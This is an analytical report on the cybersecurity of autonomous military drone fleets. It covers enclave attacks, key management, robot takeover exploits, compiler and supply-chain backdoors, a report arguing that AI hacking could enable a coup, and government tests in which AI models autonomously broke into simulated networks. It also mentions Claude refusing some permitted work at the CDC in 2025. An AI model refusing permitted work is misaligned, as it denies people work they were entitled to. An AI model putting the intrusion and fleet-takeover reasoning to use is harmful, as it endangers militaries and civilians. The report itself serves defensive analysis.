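Encryption can protect the data stored on a captured drone, but an autonomous drone has to carry the key, because it may need to restart in mid-air with nobody there to enter a password. If the key is stored in ordinary memory beside the encrypted data, a captor can read both.

Designers can put the key in a secure chip, which calculates with the key but never reveals it. The flight computer passes the chip a message and its tag, and the chip reports only whether the tag is correct. The chip can also keep the storage locked unless the drone starts up with approved software. A captor who cannot open the chip may still be able to run calculations with the key, but only while he has the chip.

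Some devices erase their keys when a sensor detects signs that someone is opening them, such as a change in light or voltage. The erasing circuit needs power, so a captor will look for a way to cut the power first. The circuit can also go off by mistake. If a hard jolt wiped the keys on one flight in a thousand, a force that flew 10,000 missions would lose the use of about ten drones. A simpler option is to load the keys just before launch into memory that goes blank without power, though this doesn't help if the drone lands intact with its battery still running.

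Anti-tamper measures can protect the secrets stored in a captured machine, and thereby the rest of the fleet. They cannot stop a captor from replacing the electronics with his own and using the airframe, motor and explosive.

American policy accepts that protecting a weapon's technology may only delay an enemy who captures it. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering intended to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical program information, roughly the technology that gives American weapons their edge. The protection must be cost-effective and suit both the harm a compromise would do and the weapon's expected exposure. It also applies to weapons sold abroad, since a foreign buyer can take one apart without having to capture it. Each weapon's protection plan covers how its keys are managed, where relevant,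 and evaluators from outside the programme check the result. The directive sets no minimum time for which the protection must withstand a laboratory's attempts to defeat it.

### Reading a protected processor for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers showed how cheaply trusted execution environments can be attacked in a laboratory. These are protected areas of a processor that are supposed to keep programs and data secret even from whoever runs the computer. They can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that they ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

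The weakness lay in the computer's main memory, which is on separate chips from the processor. The processor encrypts the data it sends there to hide it from anyone watching the connection. In current server processors this encryption is deterministic, which means the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted digits. An attacker who builds a dictionary of which encrypted digits correspond to which values can use it to work out a secret without breaking the encryption itself.

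In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic. They built the set-up for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. From an Intel server with all its security updates, they extracted the key that its attestations depend on, which let them sign false statements that a program was running under protection. They also extracted signing keys from a program in a protected area on a recent AMD processor.

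The attacker must have physical access to the computer, modify its operating system, and watch the protected program while it runs. The tests used large server processors, and many drones carry smaller chips of other designs, so the results don't show that anyone can read a particular drone's keys. The attack also would not recover keys that a drone had already erased.

The chip makers' response matters more for weapons. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. This position is defensible for processors in a guarded data centre, but it leaves an enemy who captures the machine out of the companies' threat model.

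A fix would need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), an older Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes was unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers give secrets only to processors known to be in physically secure places. An army can do that with its ground computers, but not with drones that fly over the enemy.

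Some attacks do not need a device on the memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an earlier AMD server processor, by exploiting flaws in the part of the chip that protects the secret. Secure chips are still worth having, because they make attacks more expensive and may delay the captor. But a designer who makes the whole fleet's security depend on one of them is betting that nobody will find a cheap attack during the weapon's years of service.

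### Making one capture worth less

It is safer to assume that the enemy will capture some drones and read everything stored on them, and to design the fleet so that a captured drone does little harm to the rest.

If machines share a key, an enemy who captures one may be able to compromise them all. One of the systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked was Secret, a blockchain network that promises confidential transactions. All its validating computers shared a single master key. By extracting a private key from one computer, the researchers were able to obtain the master key and break the confidentiality of the whole network.

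Suppose each flight of an army's drones carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that the enemy captures the drone and eventually reads its key. After 1,000 flights, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The army can do little to lower that figure, but it can decide how much a captured key lets the enemy do.

Suppose an army's 1,000 drones share one key, which the army changes every 30 days. If the enemy captures a drone on day 10 and its laboratory needs three days to extract the key, the enemy could send valid orders to any of the other 999 drones for the remaining 17 days.

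Now suppose each drone gets its own key, which expires after a day. The base keeps a master secret M and calculates the key for drone i on day d as

K = F(M, i, d)

where F is a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Someone who reads K from a captured drone cannot work back to M, or find the key of any other drone or any other day. By the time the laboratory has finished, the key is two days out of date, and it only ever worked for a drone the enemy already had. If the enemy has been recording encrypted radio traffic for months, the key unlocks one drone's messages from one day.

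Separate keys make it slower to send the same order to every drone, because each drone needs its own authentication tag. A thousand tags of 16 bytes each would take about two minutes to send over a link carrying 1,000 bits per second. A digital signature avoids this. The commander signs the order with a private key that never leaves the base, and every drone checks it with the matching public key. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and would take about half a second to send. A captor who reads the public key cannot use it to sign orders, so signatures are the better choice for commands. The drones still need secret keys to encrypt their video and prove that their own reports are genuine.

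This arrangement contains the damage from a captured drone, but not from a captured base. Anyone who obtains the commander's private key can command the whole fleet. Someone who obtains only M cannot sign orders, but can decrypt video and forge reports from every drone.

### Cancelling a key when nobody can reach the drone

When an army knows it has lost a drone, it can revoke that drone's keys. The base stops accepting them at once and sends the other drones a signed notice to ignore messages from the lost one. But a drone out of contact never receives the notice, and the enemy can jam the notice while using the stolen keys to pose as a friendly drone nearby.

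Keys can expire without any contact, because each drone rejects old keys by its own clock. An enemy that captures a drone can use its key only from the time it extracts the key until the key expires. If extraction takes three days, a 12-hour key will have expired before the enemy can use it. But an underwater vehicle that stays silent for 90 days needs keys that last as long. If the enemy captures it on the first day and takes three days to extract them, it can use them for nearly three months.

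Shorter key lifetimes also have drawbacks. A drone whose keys expire before it comes home can no longer prove to its own side that it is friendly. If the keys for checking orders expire as well, the drone can't be recalled. The clock also needs protection, because a drone that takes the time from civil GPS could accept an expired key after an enemy sends it a false date.

The owners also have to notice that a machine is missing. An autonomous drone that keeps radio silence may be hours overdue before anyone worries, and its owners may never learn whether it crashed into the sea or landed in enemy territory. The cautious policy is to revoke the keys of every drone that misses its deadline. Some will return late, and the base must check them by hand before trusting them again. It should not renew their keys just because they present a valid attestation, since TEE.fail showed that an attacker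 can forge one.

An army can cancel a captured drone's key in seconds, but this doesn't protect the other things the enemy takes from it. The enemy can copy the drone's AI model and use it to design decoys until the army replaces the model in its remaining drones with one that makes different mistakes.

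## Could one attacker seize a whole fleet at once?

Giving every drone its own key stops someone who captures one drone from using its secrets to command the others. But drones of the same type still run the same software, so they all share its flaws. Most mechanical faults, by contrast, affect drones separately. If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 percent chance of engine failure on a given day, the army loses about ten drones a day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance each day that an enemy finds and uses a flaw that all 1,000 share. The average loss is still ten drones a day, but the army would lose all 1,000 on the same day.

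An army can replace ten lost drones, but if an attacker takes over its entire fleet of 1,000, the army has no drones left to respond with and the attacker controls all 1,000.

Fleets may also become more tightly connected. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that most drones in Ukraine are remotely controlled and do not work together. He expects armies to move over the next several decades towards swarms of drones that coordinate with one another. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because one commander can't give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. A swarm removes that limit, so an attacker who took the commander's place could also direct the whole swarm.

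### A flaw that robots could pass on

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two four-legged and two humanoid robot models from the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that owners used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to connect the robots to Wi-Fi. The robots accepted only encrypted messages, but Unitree had written the keys permanently into the software. Makris had published those keys in July, so anyone nearby could use them to pass the robot's security check. A second mistake then let that person run any program with full control of the robot's computer.

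The published attack only made a robot restart. The researchers also said that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without further help from the attacker. This is plausible, because every robot carries the radio the attack needs, but the published demonstration did not include it.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. Neither the announcement nor the rating shows how many robots received the fix.

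A year later, Olivier Laflamme took over a Unitree G1 humanoid through different flaws and showed that it could attack another G1 nearby (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). He used only two robots in one room, so it's unclear how far the attack would spread through a warehouse. If each infected robot infected a new one every ten minutes, and always had one within range, a single infection would become more than 1,000 in 100 minutes.

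Part of Laflamme's attack depended on Unitree's cloud service, which unlocked a robot's key for any customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed this within about two months by changing its own servers, which protected every robot at once. The flaws inside the robots are slower to fix because each robot has to receive new software.

The G1 is a $20,000 machine that research laboratories buy, and its security is weak evidence about the security of a weapon whose designers gave every unit its own key. But public agencies can end up using the same products. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the four-legged models when the 2025 flaw became public.

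### Hacking as a route to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that someone could use shared flaws to seize a country. A coup normally needs soldiers willing to join it, and soldiers in established democracies rarely are. If machines replace the soldiers, someone who can hack the machines doesn't have to persuade anybody.

An attacker would not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A hacker could do the same by taking command of some machines and disabling the rest. Disabling machines is usually easier than commanding them, since it doesn't matter where a disabled machine ends up.

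In the report's example, a government centralises AI development, and only a few senior officials, including the president, can use the most advanced hacking system. Robots have replaced many soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the robots, disables some, and uses the others to impose martial law. Although he is already their commander-in-chief, he presumably has to hack them because they would refuse an illegal order.

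The argument rests on several assumptions about the future:

- AI systems are better at hacking than the best human experts.
- The armed forces have widely deployed machines that can replace soldiers completely.
- One small group has far stronger hacking ability than everyone else, including the people defending the machines.
- Most of the machines share flaws. Forethought thinks this could happen if AI from a single developer designed most of them in a hurry and reused the same software.

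Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that today's military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for such a coup, and that hacking so many systems at once may seem implausible.

The assumption about one group's lead may be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, compared the hacking ability of the best models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, and a later comparison found a smaller gap. If that continues, defenders will have tools nearly as good as the attacker's. But AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability. A government could also restrict the best systems, as in the example.

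Keeping machines offline may not protect them from an attacker. Many would be switched off in storage or on networks with no outside connection, but whoever brings new missions or software to an isolated machine may bring hostile code too, as at Creech. An attacker who controlled the update service could plant hostile code in every machine weeks ahead and set it to start on a chosen day.

Breaking into systems one at a time also gives the defenders more chances to notice. Suppose an attacker has to break into 50 separate systems, and each break-in independently has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If all 50 systems take their software from one service, the attacker may need only one break-in, which would lower the chance of an alarm to 5 percent. Someone still has to act on the alarm, which the operators in GAO's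 report did not always do.

Machines also need fuel, ammunition and repairs. A drone that flies for an hour is little use for holding a capital for a week if ground crews refuse to service it. This is a strong objection as long as people do that work, but in the future scenario robots may do it too.

Forethought proposes, among other remedies, a remote off-switch that people control and that works without relying on the machine's AI. This would let a government shut down machines that had turned against it. But if every machine has the same switch, a plotter who got control of it could disable the loyal machines, and would then have to hack only enough of the others to hold the capital.

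### The arithmetic of separate designs

The report also recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over any given design. An army that uses one design for its whole fleet then has a 10 percent chance of losing everything. If it divides the fleet equally among five independent designs, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but the chance of losing at least a fifth of the fleet rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

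On average the army loses a tenth of its fleet either way. Whether the five designs are safer depends on how much of the fleet the attacker needs.

| Share of the fleet the attacker needs | Chance of success, one design | Chance of success, five designs |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 10% | 41% |
| Two fifths | 10% | 8.1% |
| Three fifths | 10% | 0.86% |
| Four fifths | 10% | 0.046% |
| All | 10% | 0.001% |

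If a few battalions are enough for a coup, using five designs could make a coup about four times as likely. But those battalions succeeded only where nobody else intervened. If one of five designs is taken over, the army can still fight back with the other four fifths of its machines, provided they are in the right place and somebody orders them to act in time. The case for several suppliers is much stronger if each design can stop the others. An army that buys all its ships from one supplier and all its aircraft from another has two designs, but one may not be able to stop the other.

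The calculation also assumes that the designs fail independently, but five suppliers may buy the same chip or copy the same free software. If there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw in something they all share, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 1 percent, 1,000 times the figure in the table. Forethought similarly argues that suppliers are not really independent if they all use one developer's AI models to design their weapons.

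Separate designs also cost more, because the army has to train more technicians, stock more parts and check five sets of software. If spreading the same security budget over five designs raised each one's chance of being taken over from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of losing at least one would be 67 percent, and the chance of losing all five would be about 1 in 3,000.

Formal verification complicates the choice between uniform and varied designs, because a proof like seL4's is too expensive to repeat for every design. An army could use one verified kernel everywhere and vary the rest. The whole fleet's security would then depend on the proof's assumptions about the processors, so it would make sense to buy processors from more than one maker.

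### What AI attackers could do in 2026

The 10 percent in these examples is an illustration, and AI is changing the real figure. AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out a complete attack without human help. The table shows how often models succeeded in the tests AISI published in 2026.

| Range | Published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
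| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

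The Last Ones is a test range that imitates a small company network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours. Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, which is closer to a weapon than an office computer. In April the model failed on this range, but it got stuck in the office part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both ranges as small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network.

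Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building, was meant to be much harder. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security and nobody had deliberately left a way in. The task was to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting without a password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be the time of its fastest run.

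Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping attackers. The network had automatic protection software but no human or AI defenders, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that one further run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault, so the 11 successes are out of 11 completed runs.

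The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The security firm Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra on other targets in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but made no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". AISI, however, calls its own findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or a skilled human partner might well improve the results.

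These tests are more relevant to the computers behind a fleet than to the drones themselves, since none of them involved a drone or its radio. A manufacturer's office network, or the servers that prepare updates, may look a lot like Zero Energy. For such networks, economic immunity is disappearing. An attacker still has to get in, avoid detection, and obtain a model without safeguards, but if the remaining work costs a few hundred dollars, the price won't deter anyone who wants a thousand armed drones.

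An attacker might need a lead of only one model over the defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, solved it in every completed run. If defenders had only the older model and an attacker had the newer one, the defenders could have tested this network repeatedly and wrongly concluded that it was safe. This makes the coup argument more plausible than it was in 2025.

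### Finding flaws before the enemy does

Defenders can use the same abilities. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built autonomous AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found and repaired most of the flaws the organisers had planted, and also found some real, previously unknown ones. AISI also spent two weeks using AI models to search a test copy of its own research platform for security problems. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

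Finding a flaw helps a defender less once the weapon is in service, because every machine has to receive the repair. Suppose an army can update 10 of its 1,000 drones a day. Updating them all takes 100 days, and the average drone remains vulnerable for about 50. An enemy who obtains the update can find the flaw by comparing it with the old version. If this takes a day, about 990 drones are still exposed. AI is likely to speed up the enemy's analysis much more than the army's work of installing updates in hangars and on ships.

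After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It also advised them to take old systems offline if they cannot be patched or monitored. Armed forces would struggle to do either, because they have to check that a repair doesn't make a weapon unsafe, and some of their machines are at sea or sealed in storage. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, a security executive describes a similar problem in civilian infrastructure, where older operational systems may be hard to patch or unable to run modern protections. An army could send updates to every drone automatically, but then anyone who seized the update service could change the whole fleet just as fast.

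Before deployment, the developers have most of the advantages. They have the source code, the enemy usually doesn't, and one correction fixes every machine that the factory will build. But they have to search for flaws very thoroughly. If a weapon's software has 100 exploitable flaws and the developers find 95 percent of them, five remain, and an attacker may need only one. Even if they have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each flaw, they still have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one.

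A search is also limited by the tools available at the time. A weapon may stay in service for 20 years, and its attackers will have AI models that didn't exist when its developers checked it. Formal proofs hold up better against new kinds of attack, and AI could greatly reduce the work they require. A model can write a proof and a small, well-tested program can check it, so nobody has to trust the model, though people would still have to get the specification right. If AI cut the work a hundredfold, the crude estimate of 1,100 person-years for the Little Bird's original mission software would fall to 11.

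AI therefore helps defenders most with new weapons, if they use the best models before an enemy has them, and it helps attackers most against weapons already in the field. Forethought recommends giving the strongest hacking systems first to the people who secure the armed forces and the AI developers. It also recommends that several people monitor how those systems are used, because someone hired to find flaws could report most of them and keep one secret.

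## Can the suppliers be trusted?

Searching a weapon's software for flaws before delivery works only if the people who build the weapon want the flaws gone. A supplier who wants to control an army's drones can build that control into the code and parts the army buys, without having to get past the drones' defences.

Unlike an outsider, a supplier has permission to get in. The army can vet, watch and dismiss its own soldiers and technicians, but a supplier's engineers answer to another employer, often in another country, and the army may never learn their names. The drone still installs their update because the signature is correct, and the guards let their crate into the depot because someone ordered it. Shrestha and colleagues warn that a compromised component may be hard to detect once the drone is on a mission.

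### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

An army that reads a supplier's source code, the text that the supplier's programmers write, could still miss a backdoor. Before a drone can run the software, a program called a compiler translates this text into an executable, the instructions that the processor carries out. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on accepting the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, Ken Thompson (1984) explained in three steps how a compiler could add a backdoor that nobody would find in the source code.

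He started with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

Next, he pointed out that the C compiler is itself written in C, so an existing version has to translate each new one. This allows a compiler to pass on information that its source code no longer contains. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose standard code is 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it once. They can then replace the number with the symbol itself, because the compiler they are now using already translates the symbol as 11 and will build that translation into the next version.

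In the last step, Thompson passed on a backdoor instead of a number. He changed the compiler so that whenever it recognised the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he described a second change, based on the self-copying program, that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new version. The attacker compiles this once and then deletes both changes from the source. The source code of both programs is then clean, but anyone who recompiles them still gets the backdoor.

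When compiling a drone's software, the corrupted compiler could find the code that checks authentication tags and make it accept a second key. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An attacker could use the same trick in other programs that process code, or in a processor's microcode, where Thompson thought it would be almost impossible to detect.

### Checking one compiler with another

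Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect this attack by using a second compiler. Suppose an army has the source code and the executable of compiler A, which was used to compile itself. It also has compiler T, from an unrelated supplier. The check has three steps:

1. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile A's source code again. Call the result C.
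3. Compare C with the original executable of A, digit by digit.

B will look very different from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B are translations of the same source, so they should behave identically. They should then produce exactly the same output when they compile the same text, and C should match A. If A contains a hidden backdoor that copies itself, C will lack it, and A and C will differ.

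Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers. One was GCC, which is large and widely used in industry. Another was a small compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted, and the method detected the corruption.

The main assumption is that T contains nothing that would affect this test. T can be slow, lack useful features, or even contain other backdoors. The comparison forces an attacker to corrupt both compilers, whereas if an army compiled everything with T, the attacker would only have to corrupt T. Repeating the comparison with more compilers raises the number the attacker must corrupt.

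One objection is that programmers working independently tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment. Wheeler replies that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. That is convincing for accidents, but an intelligence service with people at both suppliers could deliberately plant the backdoor in both compilers.

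The check also needs a trustworthy computer to run on and a trustworthy program to make the comparison. The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler found that many organisations could not recreate their own executables because they had not recorded all the settings.

A match proves that the executable corresponds to the source code, but someone still has to read the source code to check whether it is harmless.

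### Hidden circuits

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Many companies help produce a modern chip, including those that license out parts of the design, make the design software, run the factory and package the chip. Any of them may be able to add a trojan.

Engineers can test a chip by giving it inputs and checking its outputs, but this can miss a trojan that stays inactive until the attacker sends the chip one particular number. If that number has 64 binary digits, a tester trying a billion values per second would need about 584 years to try them all.

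Inspecting the circuits works better, but it is slow and incomplete. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a trojan made only by altering the chemical treatment of existing transistors, so the chip looks normal under ordinary optical inspection. Their example made the keys from a random-number generator much easier to guess, but the chip still passed its built-in test. Other researchers later showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes.

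Inspecting a chip that closely means taking it apart, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a batch of 10,000 and the buyer takes apart 100 at random, the chance of finding any of the altered ones is about 10 percent. Inspection is much more likely to catch a trojan that is in every chip, provided the buyer has a trustworthy copy of the design to compare the chips with.

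### The backdoor in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many Linux systems. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it, and the early contributions were useful. In 2022 other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish new versions.

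In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a script in the release package inserted it when somebody built the program. The script was missing from the public repository, where other programmers would normally read the source. On some Linux systems, the code altered the program that handles remote logins, letting the holder of one secret key run commands on the computer.

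Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to XZ. He published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

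The case is strong evidence that an attacker can become a supplier by doing useful work for two or three years. It does little to show that public source code protects its users, because Freund was not reviewing the code and might never have looked at it if the backdoor had run faster.

A design like the Little Bird's would limit the harm from such a backdoor if the affected program ran inside the camera's virtual machine. It would protect a ground station much less, because someone with full control of the computer there could change a mission before anyone signed it.

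### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured thousands. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged approving the pager operation.

Hezbollah's pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a real Taiwanese company, which said a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. The batteries contained hidden explosives. Hezbollah had chosen pagers partly because it feared Israel could track or hack mobile phones, and that choice led it to buy devices from Israel.

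The planners of the XZ backdoor wanted access to computers that they could use later. The pagers were themselves the weapon, so the attackers only had to send the signal that set them off. Reading all of the pagers' software would not have revealed the explosive. An army that buys drones has a similar problem, but it expects to find explosives in the crate and may overlook a second way to detonate them.

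### Contractors inside American military systems

Unlike Hezbollah, which was buying secretly through intermediaries, the Pentagon buys from large companies it knows well. Two cases from 2025 show that it still had trouble seeing what those companies' people and software were doing.

In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud computer systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered commands for the engineers, but many of them lacked the expertise to recognise and stop a harmful command. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had planted anything harmful. Microsoft said that it had told the government about the arrangement and followed government rules. Within days the company announced that engineers in China would no longer provide this support, and in August Defense Secretary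 Pete Hegseth ordered an outside audit.

The second case involved a prototype of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control network, which the drone maker Anduril was building with partners including the software company Palantir. A September 2025 Army memo told officials to treat the prototype as "very high risk". It warned that the Army could not control what users saw, track what they did or verify that the software was secure. One outside company's application had 25 serious code flaws, and others had not completed a security review.

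After the memo became public in October, the Army's chief information officer said the review process had worked as intended by finding problems for engineers to fix. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are plausible, since the system was an early prototype and the Army's own staff had found the flaws. The memo is evidence that an army can connect a supplier's software to its command network before it knows what the software does, but it is not evidence that an enemy got in.

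### Suppliers that can switch off a service

Some suppliers can stop a military system openly and lawfully. SpaceX's Starlink satellites have carried much of Ukraine's military communication since 2022. That September, Ukraine asked Elon Musk, who runs the company, to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack by unmanned boats on the Russian fleet, and he refused. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but later retracted that claim. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered coverage cut over parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

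In early 2026, the same control worked in Ukraine's favour. Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals and begun fitting them to drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry responded by limiting service in Ukraine to terminals on an approved list, and Russian units lost their connections. Some Ukrainian soldiers who had not yet registered their terminals lost service too.

A supplier that cuts a satellite link disables a weapon that relies on it but does not take the weapon over. The supplier can still decide a battle by choosing when and where to cut the link. An autonomous drone could keep operating without the link, but its owners might be unable to recall it.

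### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the large language model Claude, produced unusually detailed evidence about whether an AI supplier can alter or disable a model that armed forces are already using. The Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Its terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

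In March 2026, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred it from supplying sensitive military systems. Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that he issued two designations, each under a different law. The company challenged each one in a different court.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company, wrote the memo that justified the decision. Judge Rita Lin quotes it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's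 use in one operation, and that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its restrictions.

Anthropic answered that once it had delivered a model, it could not access the model, change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon typed into it. A delivered model stays the same until somebody replaces it, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement first. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the other court it had no "kill switch". The evidence in California came from Anthropic's own head of public-sector business, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. Anthropic's chief executive had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in the questioned operation.

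The government then changed its emphasis. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later told the court that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, and that access to a model already in use was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

At a hearing in July, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, said that soldiers can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot look inside an advanced AI model in the same way, so each update might contain a new restriction that the company had not disclosed (Parloff 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, notes posted during the hearing). His example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some permitted work in 2025. The court record shows that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked with the government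 to correct the problem.

Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every company's advanced AI models are opaque. He added that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, rather than take a public stand over contract terms.

The two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering secret acts, not open disagreement over a contract, and found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also noted that many suppliers of Pentagon computer systems could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected.

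On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority relied on the company's acknowledgement that it builds restrictions into Claude. They had no reason to doubt its good intentions, but held that a bad motive was not required. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to a report Formosa Deportiva carries under ABC News' headline, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In October, Anthropic asked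 the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

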